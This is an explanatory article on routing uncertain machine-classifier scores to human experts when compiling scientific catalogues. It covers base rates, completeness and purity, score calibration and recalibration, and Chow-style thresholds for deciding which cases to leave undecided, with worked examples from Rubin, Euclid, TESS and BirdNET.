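# Sending uncertain AI classifications to human experts when building scientific catalogues

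## How candidates become catalogue entries

A scientific catalogue is a list of objects of one kind, such as exploding stars or planets around other stars, with a position and some measured properties for each. Astronomers compile catalogues from surveys, in which a telescope images large areas of sky and software records everything it detects. Most detections do not belong in a given catalogue, so a person or program has to decide which ones do.

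The largest surveys now produce far more detections than people can look at. The first data release from Euclid, a European space telescope, contains about 900 million detected sources, according to Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile sends out an alert whenever something in the sky changes, and it generated about one million alerts on one night in February 2026 and about two million on the next. Its ten-year survey did not begin until 30 June, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026), and the observatory eventually expects up to seven million alerts a night. Classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to sort objects into classes, therefore classify most objects, and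 people examine a small remainder.

### From detection to entry

One of those February alerts shows the usual path. On 19 February 2026 Rubin took an image of a patch of sky, and its software subtracted a template built from earlier images of the same patch. A point of light remained. At this stage it was a candidate, meaning an object or signal that may belong in a catalogue but that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. It could have been an exploding star, an asteroid, or a flaw in the image.

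A classifier had already given the detection a score, a number expressing how strongly it resembled a real change in the sky rather than an artefact. *GOATS* (Soraisam, Avner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's filter passed only alerts that scored above 0.9 and met a few other conditions meant to exclude extended and moving objects. A cut-off that candidates must exceed to go forward is called a threshold. Team members watched the remaining alerts arrive in a chat channel and vetted them there. Vetting means examining candidates, by person or machine, and then accepting, rejecting or grading them. Here the vetters also had to decide whether the object was bright enough and well enough placed for the telescopes available that night.

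The team picked this candidate within seven minutes of the alert and requested an observation from one of the Gemini telescopes within 21 minutes. The resulting spectrum, which spreads the object's light by wavelength, best matched a Type Ic supernova, a standard class of exploding star. The team reported the discovery to the Transient Name Server, the registry for such objects, where it became AT 2026hnt. Over the two nights, the team followed up 16 objects out of roughly three million alerts and obtained spectra for seven.

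In almost every catalogue built this way, a classifier's score must be calibrated, meaning checked against observed frequencies and corrected, before it can be read as a probability. Until then, a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the object is real. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) prepared several neural networks to search for gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings). They noted in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* that the same threshold of 0.9 could yield samples with very different shares of real lenses, depending on the network.

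Acceptance into a catalogue also does not prove that a candidate is real. In planet searches, software flags a "threshold-crossing event" whenever a star's periodic dimming is strong enough. Liu (2026), in *Transit Searches for Habitable-Zone Exoplanets with Artificial Intelligence*, defines such an event as an input to vetting, not a classification. Even after vetting, many published catalogues still call their entries candidates. The Euclid lens catalogue grades its entries from "sure" to "possible". When astronomers took additional spectra of 12 of its systems, one "sure" lens showed signs of not being a lens, although blurring by the atmosphere may have affected the measurement. Lines and colleagues also publish a continuous score for each system so that readers can choose a cutoff that suits their own work.

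### What a catalogue is for

Where to draw that line depends on what the reader plans to do, and there are two main uses.

One use is following up single objects, where other astronomers use the entries to decide where to point a telescope. A spectroscopic survey due to begin in late 2026 is intended to measure distances for 10,000 lenses, and astronomers can also use the Euclid catalogue to watch for supernovae behind known lenses. They waste telescope time on false entries and miss discoveries when real objects are left out. A missed discovery matters much more if the object is one of a handful of its type than if there are thousands like it.

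The other use is population statistics, which measure how common a kind of object is and how its numbers vary with size, distance or age. The Kepler space telescope's catalogue, which was vetted entirely by software, is mainly for estimating how often stars have planets of various kinds. Errors can badly distort such estimates. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study of small planets with Earth-like orbital periods around Sun-like stars, in which the estimated frequency changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a few candidates were real. Few such planets turn up in the data, so each doubtful entry can greatly change the estimate.

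Researchers can use a flawed catalogue for a population study as long as they know how large its errors are. To find out, they must measure two kinds of error separately.

### Completeness and purity

Suppose a survey yields 1,000,000 objects, including 1,000 of the kind wanted (the "real" objects). At its chosen threshold, a classifier accepts 95% of the real objects and 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. Each object falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is real and whether the classifier accepts it.

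| | Real objects | Other objects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Rejected | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of real objects among everything examined, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

Completeness is the share of real objects that end up in the catalogue. If everything the classifier accepts becomes an entry, the catalogue contains 950 of the 1,000 real objects, so its completeness is 95%. Machine-learning researchers call this recall.

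Purity is the share of catalogue entries that are real, which here is 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%. Machine learning researchers call this precision, and the Kepler papers use the term reliability. Kepler's term is slightly narrower because it counts only the false entries caused by noise in the instrument or the star. It leaves out other false entries, such as those caused by a pair of stars eclipsing each other, which can also mimic a planet.

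Completeness and purity are easy to confuse because both have the 950 correctly accepted objects as their numerator. Completeness is 950 divided by the number of real objects, including those the classifier missed, while purity is 950 divided by the number of catalogue entries, including those that should not be there. Astronomers can estimate purity by examining some of the entries more closely. Completeness is harder to measure because the missed objects are among 989,060 rejected candidates that nobody has examined.

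With both figures in hand, a population study can recover the true number of objects from a very impure catalogue:

true number = entries × purity ÷ completeness

In the example, this gives 10,940 × 0.0868 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,000. The correction is only as accurate as the two rates, which must be measured for the particular kind of object under study. A classifier that finds nearly all the bright objects but only half of the faint ones has a respectable average completeness, but using that average to correct the number of faint objects would give the wrong count.

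Accuracy, the share of all objects that the classifier sorts correctly, is not very useful here. The classifier in the example is 99.0% accurate, but a program that rejected every object would be 99.9% accurate and produce an empty catalogue.

### Why rarity creates the need for review

A catalogue in which eleven entries out of twelve are wrong looks like the work of a bad classifier. The classifier in the example is actually rather good, and the trouble comes from the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of real objects accepted and *f* the share of other objects accepted, then

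purity = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Changing only the base rate for the same classifier (*c* = 95%, *f* = 1%) gives the following results for 1,000,000 objects.

| Base rate | Real objects accepted | Others accepted | Purity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

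From the second row down, the number of false acceptances barely changes, because nearly all the objects in every row are of the wrong kind, while the real ones become ten times scarcer at each step. Testing a classifier on a balanced sample, with as many real objects as others, is therefore a very poor way to predict how it will perform on a survey. The same program would have a purity of 99% on the test and 8.7% in use.

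Real base rates are often lower than the one in the example. Fewer than 0.1% of observed galaxies act as strong lenses. Lines and colleagues estimated a rate of one per several thousand objects in the sample they searched, after simple cuts on brightness and compactness had reduced the 900 million sources to 68 million. Such cuts take little computing and raise the base rate before any classifier runs, but a real object that fails them is lost before it can be scored.

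*Spec-o3* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a search for cataclysmic variables (close pairs of stars in which a white dwarf pulls matter off its companion) in the archive of LAMOST, a Chinese spectroscopic survey. Automated screening reduced roughly 10 million spectra to about 170,000 candidates. Experts inspected those by eye and confirmed 323. The screening made the confirmed objects about 59 times more common among the candidates than in the archive, but the experts still looked at more than 500 spectra for each one they confirmed.

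A better classifier would raise purity substantially only if it accepted far fewer objects that don't belong in the catalogue. In the running example, accepting 100% of the real objects instead of 95% raises purity only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To reach 90% purity without losing any of the 950 real objects, the classifier would have to accept about one in 9,500 of the others instead of one in 100. Raising the threshold also increases purity, but it loses more real objects. If a stricter threshold accepted 60% of the real objects and 0.01% of the others, the catalogue would hold 600 real entries and about 100 false ones, for a purity of 86%, and would miss 400 real objects.

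Human review can avoid that trade-off. The team keeps the lenient threshold and has people check the 10,940 accepted objects. At 30 seconds per object, this takes about 91 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for the full million. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the catalogue would contain 950 entries, all real.

Reviewing accepted objects can raise purity but not completeness, because reviewers never see the 50 real objects that the classifier rejected. Reviewers' mistakes lower completeness further. If they wrongly reject one in ten of the real objects they see, completeness falls from 95% to 85.5%. In the Euclid lens search, the networks rejected about 60 million objects without human review. The choice of which objects people review therefore largely determines what the catalogue can contain.

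### Abstention, deferral and triage

Research on this choice uses three terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose the point of light that became AT 2026hnt had scored close to the threshold.

- Abstention: the classifier gives no verdict on the point of light, whatever happens to it afterwards.
- Deferral: the system hands the point of light to a particular supernova specialist, because it expects that specialist to judge the case better than the classifier would.
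- Triage: the team puts the point of light in 40th place in the night's queue, because there are more alerts than anyone has time to vet.

Abstention, deferral and triage can each happen without the others. A classifier may abstain on an object that no one ever looks at again. Deferral requires an estimate of how well the specialist does on similar cases, while abstention requires only an estimate of how well the classifier does. Triage requires neither estimate, and applies just as well when the classifier is confident about every object. In the running example, a team with time for 2,000 inspections would still have to choose which 2,000 of the 10,940 accepted objects to inspect.

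The word "triage" is used more loosely in the literature. *RevolIACT* (2026), a proposal for a network of gamma-ray telescopes, uses "alert triage" for a program that ranks alerts by scientific interest and chance of detection, then assigns the best ones to telescopes without waiting for a human decision. The scarce resource there is observing time, while in catalogue work it is usually expert attention. A shortage of expert attention can affect which objects enter a catalogue as much as any classifier does. Holloway and colleagues set several of the Euclid cut-offs according to how many objects volunteers and researchers could inspect, so a real lens could be left out of the catalogue without any expert having rejected it.

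## When a classifier's score can be read as a probability

A survey team that wants to send only the doubtful candidates to experts needs to know how often objects with a given score turn out to be real, and an uncalibrated score does not show this.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if, at every score *s*, the share of real objects among those with that score is also *s*:

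P(real | score = *s*) = *s*

If a classifier's score can be read as a probability, about 80 of every 100 objects that score 0.8 should be real. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies this to classifiers with many classes by using only the class the network rates highest. Among predictions with confidence *p*, a share *p* should be correct.

Calibration describes groups of objects. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single candidate is either real or it isn't, so no score strictly between 0 and 1 can be exactly right for it. Whether a classifier looks calibrated therefore depends on the group chosen. If its scores are too low for bright objects and too high for faint ones, the errors can cancel, making it look calibrated on the whole sample.

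A classifier can also rank objects perfectly and be badly calibrated. Suppose that, in the previous section's survey of 1,000,000 objects, a classifier gives the 1,000 real ones a score of 0.60 and the rest 0.55. Anyone working down the list from the top would find all the real objects first. But the scores don't work as probabilities, because all the objects at 0.60 are real and none of those at 0.55 are. Accuracy, unlike ranking and calibration, depends on the threshold. This classifier is 100% accurate with a threshold of 0.58, but at 0.50 it accepts everything and is 0.1% accurate.

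A program that gives every object a score of 0.001, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one object from another.

Triage needs only a good ranking, but calibration matters when a team wants to estimate how many errors it will make by accepting everything above some score, or how many real objects a list contains. If 10,000 candidates have calibrated scores that average 0.3, about 3,000 of them should be real.

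### Measuring calibration when almost nothing is real

The usual check is a reliability diagram. The team takes objects whose true class it knows, excluding any used for training, and sorts them by score into bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin, it plots the share of real objects against the mean score. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high (overconfidence).

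Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between the mean score and the share of real objects, with each bin weighted by how many objects it holds:

ECE = Σ (objects in bin ÷ all objects) × |share real − mean score|

That weighting causes problems in searches for rare objects. Suppose the accepted objects in the running example all scored about 0.9 and the rejected ones about 0.001.

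| | Objects | Mean score | Share real | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 10,940 | 0.900 | 0.087 | 0.813 |
| Rejected | 989,060 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00095 |

The expected calibration error is 0.0098, or about 1%, well below the 4% to 10% that Guo and colleagues found in most of the image and text classifiers they tested. But the score of an accepted candidate implies a 90% chance that it is real, when the true chance is 9%. The average hides this discrepancy because rejected objects outnumber accepted ones by 90 to 1. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises a related problem, that averaging within bins can hide individual predictions that are very wrong.

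The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each object's score and its true label, which is 1 if the object is real and 0 if it is not. Lower is better. The classifier above has a Brier score of 0.0082. Scoring every object zero gives 0.0010, which is about eight times better. If the team corrected the classifier's scores to the true shares in the table, its Brier score would fall to 0.0009, only slightly better than scoring every object zero.

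Lane describes a three-part split of the Brier score that explains this result. The first part measures miscalibration, the second measures how well the scores separate objects into groups with different shares of real ones, and the third depends only on the base rate. When one object in 1,000 is real, the third part is about 0.001, so even a perfect classifier can improve on it by only that much.

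A catalogue team should therefore measure calibration among the candidates that might become entries, and state how many objects each bin contains. It could also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.81 here, though this figure is erratic when a bin holds only a few objects.

### Three ways to recalibrate a score

A neural network's scores often need correcting before they can be read as probabilities. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 classes and measured a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design that was less accurate. They traced part of the problem to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training penalty by making its scores more extreme. In one run, the error rate on new images fell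 from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. However, Lane cites work that found some newer networks among the best calibrated.

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression convert a trained classifier's scores without changing the classifier. Each needs labelled objects that were not used in training. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on the logit, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2.

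Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, *T*. The team picks the *T* that makes the known labels most probable. With two classes, a *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. For example, *T* = 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. Two-class scaling doesn't change the order of the objects or move any of them across 0.5. Because the team fits only one number, a fairly small labelled sample is enough.

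Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a number *a* and adds a number *b*. The team fits both in the same way. Adding *b* raises or lowers all the scores, so some can cross 0.5, but the order of the objects does not change as long as *a* is positive.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled objects by score, counts each real object as 1 and each of the others as 0, and averages neighbouring values wherever they fall as the score rises. Suppose five objects, from lowest score to highest, turn out to be not real, not real, real, not real, real. The third and fourth are out of order, so each gets 0.5, and the calibrated values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The method never reverses the order of two objects, though it creates ties. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs far more data, because with little data it can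 assign a probability of 1 based on a single object, as it did here.

On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Guo and colleagues concluded that simple corrections usually work best. They assumed that the labelled objects came from the same population as those the classifier would later score.

That assumption is hard to meet in a search for rare objects. A random sample of 10,000 objects from the running example would contain about ten real ones, too few to fit most models. Teams therefore tend to assemble labelled sets with a much higher proportion of real objects than the sky contains, and then have to correct for the difference.

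### Correcting for a different base rate

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an object is real are the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by a factor for the evidence. That factor is how much more often real objects produce such data than other objects do. If real objects look the same in the training set as in the survey, and the others do too, the factor is the same in both places and only the base rate changes. Dividing out the old base rate and putting in the new one gives

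survey odds = score odds × (survey base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of real and other objects, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a candidate is real, given training odds of 1. If only one survey object in 1,000 is real, the survey odds are 1/999. Multiplying 9 by 1/999 gives corrected odds of about 0.00901, and the probability that the candidate is real is 0.00901 ÷ 1.00901, or about 0.9% instead of 90%.

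| Score from equal classes | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 |

All the useful candidates score 0.999 or higher, where a small error in the score can greatly change the corrected probability. If a classifier gives 0.999 when the calibrated score should be 0.99, the corrected probability comes out as 50% when it should be 9%. A team needs thousands of labelled objects with very high scores to detect such an error.

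On the logit scale, the correction subtracts 6.9 from every score. Platt scaling can make that shift through *b*, but temperature scaling cannot, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured calibration error without the correction. In a biological dataset with 70 ordinary cases for each rare one, discarding ordinary cases until the classes were equal raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set that remained, about 50 cases, because a control trained on a balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But the control had the same wrong base rate, so it can't separate the effect of the base rate from that of the sample size. In a larger dataset that kept plenty of training cases, the error still rose from 0.022 to 0.123.

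Liu balanced the classes by adding synthetic rare cases, made by interpolating between real ones, and the base-rate formula did not correct the resulting scores. The formula assumes that only the frequency of the rare class changes, but the synthetic cases also change what that class looks like. Platt scaling fitted on real held-out cases reduced the average error across five datasets from 0.061 to 0.021. Astronomers who train on simulated objects have the same reason to check their scores against real ones.

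Training at the true base rate does not guarantee that scores can be read as probabilities either. In simulations with a fixed number of training examples, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that predicted probabilities became more inflated as the rare class got rarer.

### Calibrating on one telescope and scoring another's candidates

NASA's TESS satellite has found thousands of unconfirmed planet candidates. *ExoNet* (Islam, 2026) trained a neural network to score them and used temperature scaling to correct its overconfidence. The best temperature was 1.573. The correction reduced the share of 4,720 unconfirmed candidates scoring above 85% from 37.5% to 23.3%.

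Some drop was inevitable, because dividing the logits by 1.573 means that a candidate now needs an original score of about 0.94 to reach 0.85. Any temperature above 1 would have left fewer candidates with high scores, whether or not the new scores were more accurate. On labelled data, the Brier score improved only from 0.0919 to 0.0901.

Islam trained the classifier on 7,585 labelled Kepler signals, of which 36% were confirmed planets, and set aside 15% of the signals to fit the temperature. The TESS candidates have shorter orbits, with a median period of 4.4 days, compared with 11.3 days for the planets in the training set. The TESS catalogue also omits the metal content of the candidates' stars, which helps to identify eclipsing pairs of stars, and Islam expects this omission to raise the scores.

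The network also had no light curves (records of a star's brightness over time) for any of the TESS candidates or for 99.8% of the training signals, so it judged them from catalogue values such as orbital period and apparent size. Islam also weighted the training data to make up for the shortage of planets. Such weighting tends to raise scores, and temperature scaling cannot undo that shift.

As evidence that the correction worked, Islam points out that 23.3%, the share of candidates scoring above 85%, is closer to the known confirmation rate for TESS candidates. This is weak evidence. The paper gives two very different figures for comparison. Astronomers have confirmed 720 of 7,821 candidates, or 9%, but that figure depends on how much telescope time they have had, and many of the rest may be planets. The paper also gives an estimate that 40% to 60% of such candidates are genuine. Neither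 figure is comparable with the share scoring above 85%, because the number of planets a calibrated classifier predicts depends on its average score.

A proper test would take TESS candidates that astronomers have since confirmed or ruled out, group them by score, and compare each group's scores with the fraction that proved to be planets. ExoNet scores 1,098 candidates above 85%. If its scores are calibrated for TESS, at least about 930 of these candidates should be planets. Until someone runs this test, the scores are useful for deciding which candidates to observe first, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many are real.

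### A prior for each kind of false positive

A single base rate is too crude when several different things can mimic a planet. Hadjigeorghiou, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *RAVEN*, describe a program for vetting TESS candidates that makes a separate correction for each. They simulated planets and seven kinds of false positive and added the signals to real TESS data. For each kind, they trained two classifiers to tell it from a planet, using equal numbers of both, and averaged the two scores. They then corrected the average with prior probabilities, which express how likely each kind of signal is before anyone examines the candidate:

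prior = chance that the system exists × chance that its signal is detectable × chance that a search recovers it × chance that the signal comes from the right star

The last factor matters only for false positives on neighbouring stars. Multiplying the other three for a typical star gives the following values.

| Source of the signal | Exists | Detectable | Recovered | Prior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
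| Planet orbiting the target star | 0.302 | 0.0249 | 0.389 | 0.0029 |
| Eclipsing pair of stars | 0.039 | 0.1978 | 0.956 | 0.0074 |
| Planet orbiting an unseen companion star | 0.045 | 0.0047 | 0.464 | 0.0001 |

Close pairs of stars are much rarer than planets, but their eclipses are so much easier to detect that they produce 2.5 times as many signals. A score of 0.9 in favour of a planet over an eclipsing pair therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.78. If the alternative is a planet orbiting an unseen companion, the same score corresponds to a probability above 0.99, because those signals are hardly ever detectable.

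Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues could not calculate a prior for an eighth group, signals caused by varying stars and instrument noise. Their number depends on the search software and any earlier vetting, and the known TESS candidates came from several searches. The team instead requires a score above 0.9 against this group, with no base-rate correction. If noise signals were ten times as common as planets, an uncorrected 0.9 would mean a 47% chance of a planet. The cut may be stricter than that suggests, because when the team inspected high-scoring test signals from the noise group, all those above 0.87 turned out to be real eclipses that had slipped into the sample. However, those signals all came from the team's own search, and another search could produce different noise.

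The program's final figure, the "RAVEN probability", is the lowest result from the separate comparisons, not the overall probability that the candidate is a planet. The team accepts a candidate as a planet if it scores above 0.99 against each of the seven simulated kinds of false positive. Because the small chances of each kind add up, a candidate scoring exactly 0.99 in every comparison would have an overall probability of about 93%, even before counting noise.

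Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues also tested the program on 1,361 TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified. It scored 210 planets, five false positives and a duplicate entry for a known planet above 0.99. The false positives made up 2.3% of these, though scores that high should mean an error rate below 1%. All five were eclipsing stars that looked like planets more than eight times as wide as Earth, a size at which small stars and giant planets are hard to tell apart by brightness alone. The team no longer accepts planets above that size. With that rule and two other precautions, 68 planets and no false positives passed. This is encouraging, but with only 68 cases the true error rate could still be as high as 4%.

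### One score scale for thousands of species

BirdNET, a program that identifies birds in sound recordings, covers more than 6,000 species and gives each identification a score between 0 and 1. In their 2024 guidelines for using these scores, Connor Wood and Stefan Kahl warn that the scores are not probabilities, although they look like them, and that the same score can correspond to different levels of accuracy for different species.

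Species differ in how often they call near the recorder and in how many other sounds resemble their calls. For a common bird with a distinctive song, identifications that score 0.8 might be right 95% of the time. For a scarce bird that sounds like a common one, they might be right 20% of the time. A single conversion from score to probability, fitted to equal numbers of both, would give 58%, which is too low for the common bird and too high for the scarce one.

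The remedy is to fit a separate curve for each species. Someone picks clips from across the range of scores, listens to them and marks each identification as right or wrong. A logistic regression fitted to these marks then converts scores to probabilities, much as in Platt scaling. If both invented species had curves with *a* = 1, a 90% chance of being right would require a score of 0.65 for the common bird and 0.993 for the scarce one.

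Wood and Kahl also describe a simpler approach, in which people check the identifications at or above a chosen score, without converting scores to probabilities. That may be the only option for a species with too few recordings to fit a curve. Even a good curve is specific to the place where the recordings were made. If the scarce bird were ten times scarcer at another site and its lookalike were as common as at the first, a score of 0.8 would mean about a 2% chance that the identification was correct, instead of 20%.

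## Which cases the classifier should leave undecided

A survey team can use calibrated scores to decide which candidates an expert should review, by weighing the time each review would take against the mistakes it would prevent.

### Two thresholds from three costs

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow analysed which cases a classifier should leave undecided. The 1957 paper was about machines that read printed characters. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces research on confidence-based abstention back to these two papers.

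Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a candidate is real, and suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. The team has three options.

- Accept the candidate automatically. It is a false entry with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false entry.
- Reject it automatically. The expected cost is *p* × the cost of a missed object.
- Review it. The cost is that of one review, whatever the candidate turns out to be.

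Accepting a candidate has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *p*, the probability that it belongs in the catalogue, is above 1 − (loss from review ÷ loss from a false entry). Rejecting it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *p* is below loss from review ÷ loss from a missed object. The classifier should leave candidates between these two thresholds undecided.

Suppose a false entry is 10 times as bad as using an expert's time for one review, and a missed object is 50 times as bad. If a review takes 30 seconds, a false entry is as bad as losing five minutes of expert time, and a missed object is as bad as losing 25 minutes. The upper threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90, and the lower one is 1/50 = 0.02.

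| Probability real | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 1 | Review |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 42.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 47.5 | 1 | Accept |

The band narrows as reviews become more expensive. In this example it closes when a review costs 8.3. Above that cost, the team should review nothing and accept every candidate with a probability above 1/6. Reviewer errors also narrow the band, because their expected cost adds to the cost of each review. If a missed object cost 1,000 instead of 50, the lower threshold would fall to 0.001. That is the base rate in the earlier survey of 1,000,000 objects, so the team would break even by inspecting every object, even without a classifier.

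Real objects and impostors may also take different amounts of time to review. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the two thresholds that account for this difference. If confirming a real object took 3 units of time and dismissing an impostor still took 1, the upper threshold in the example would drop from 0.90 to 0.75, while the lower one would hardly change.

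### Why a single confidence cut-off gives the wrong band

The usual form of Chow's rule assigns the same loss to both types of error. If an error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of *c*, the undecided band runs from *c* to 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the classifier decides only candidates with probabilities below 0.2 or above 0.8. This is equivalent to a single cut-off on confidence, the probability of the more likely class.

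A single cut-off always centres the undecided band on 0.5, which is wrong when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Suppose 100,000 candidates fall into four groups with calibrated probabilities.

| Probability real | Candidates | Real objects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 90,000 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 6,000 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 2,850 |

With the same costs of 1, 10 and 50, four policies compare as follows.

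| Policy | Reviews | False entries | Missed objects | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review from 0.02 to 0.90 | 7,000 | 150 | 90 | 13,000 |
| Confidence cut-off of 0.90 | 1,000 | 150 | 390 | 22,000 |
| Confidence cut-off of 0.98 | 10,000 | 0 | 90 | 14,500 |
| No review, accept above 1/6 | 0 | 650 | 390 | 26,000 |

A cut-off of 0.90 is right for acceptances but discards 300 real objects in the group at 0.05. A cut-off of 0.98 saves those objects, but the team then does 3,000 reviews to remove 150 false entries, twice as many as removing those entries is worth.

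Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold a candidate's probability falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With an upper threshold of 0.90, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.93 or 0.99. This requirement is weaker than the one in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), which objects that the rule needs exact probabilities and that nobody has these in practice. A team can therefore concentrate its calibration data around the two thresholds.

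Mao also recounts an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one. A weaker classifier can give high confidence scores to its mistakes on a particular kind of candidate. A second program, trained to decide when to abstain, could learn to recognise those candidates.

### Selective risk and the automated share

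Many teams cannot quantify the harm of missing an object. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, describe two approaches that don't require this. A team can set the highest error rate it will tolerate and automate as many cases as possible within that limit, or it can set the share of cases it must automate and minimize the error rate. Ruggieri and Pugnana also distinguish abstaining on ambiguous cases, the subject here, from abstaining on cases unlike the training data, which needs different methods.

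Both alternatives use the same two quantities. The automated share is the fraction of cases that the classifier decides, which the literature calls coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

selective risk = wrong automatic decisions ÷ all automatic decisions

Each confidence threshold gives one selective risk and one automated share. Plotting the risk against the share for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured such curves for several image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 when it decided every image. The last column below is calculated from their results.

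| Target error | Selective risk on test images | Automated share | Error rate among images added at this step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% | 9% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% | 22% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% | 37% |

Moving from the first row to the second raises the average error by only 0.6 percentage points, but 9% of the added images are misclassified. The cost rule applies to these added images, not to the average. If one mistake is as bad as ten extra reviews, automating more images is worthwhile as long as fewer than 10% of the added ones are misclassified, so the team should stop at an automated share of around 85%.

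Harder problems leave many more images for people to classify. On a similar collection with 100 classes, the network could classify 21% of images automatically with a 2% error target, and 45% with a 5% target. The measure of confidence matters too. On ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest class score with a measure of how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. With 60% of images automated, the error rate was 10% using the highest score and more than 20% using the other measure.

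### Choosing a threshold with a bounded error rate

If a team tries many thresholds on a labelled sample and picks one that just meets its target error rate, the true error rate may well be higher than the target, because some thresholds meet it on that sample by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for this.

1. Take a random sample of labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
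2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the cases above it (*n*) and the classifier's errors among them (*k*).
3. Find the highest true error rate *b* that could plausibly have produced so few errors, by solving Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n*−*j*) = δ ÷ *t*, where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*.
4. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to automate more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

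Here δ is the chance of failure that the team accepts, and *t* is the number of thresholds it will try, which is 13 for a sample of 5,000. Dividing δ by *t* makes each test stricter, because trying more thresholds gives more chances for one to pass by luck. The procedure needs only confidence scores that rank cases well, so they do not have to be calibrated.

With δ = 0.001 and 13 thresholds, the guarantee of an error rate below 1% requires at least 943 automated cases in the labelled sample, even if the classifier gets all of them right.

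The published CIFAR-10 bounds are tighter than this formula allows. For the 1% target, the paper reports an error rate of 0.79% on about 3,900 automated cases, or about 31 errors, and a bound of 0.99%. With those numbers, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, and a 1% bound would have allowed only about 17 errors. The error rate on separate test images stayed below 1%, but a team that needs the guarantee should calculate the bound itself.

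Like recalibration, the guarantee holds only if the labelled sample and the future cases come from the same population.

### Choosing thresholds for a fixed amount of review

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from the number of reviews a team can do. They try many pairs of thresholds and calculate how many cases each pair sends to a reviewer, who they assume is always right. They keep the pairs that give the best result for each amount of review.

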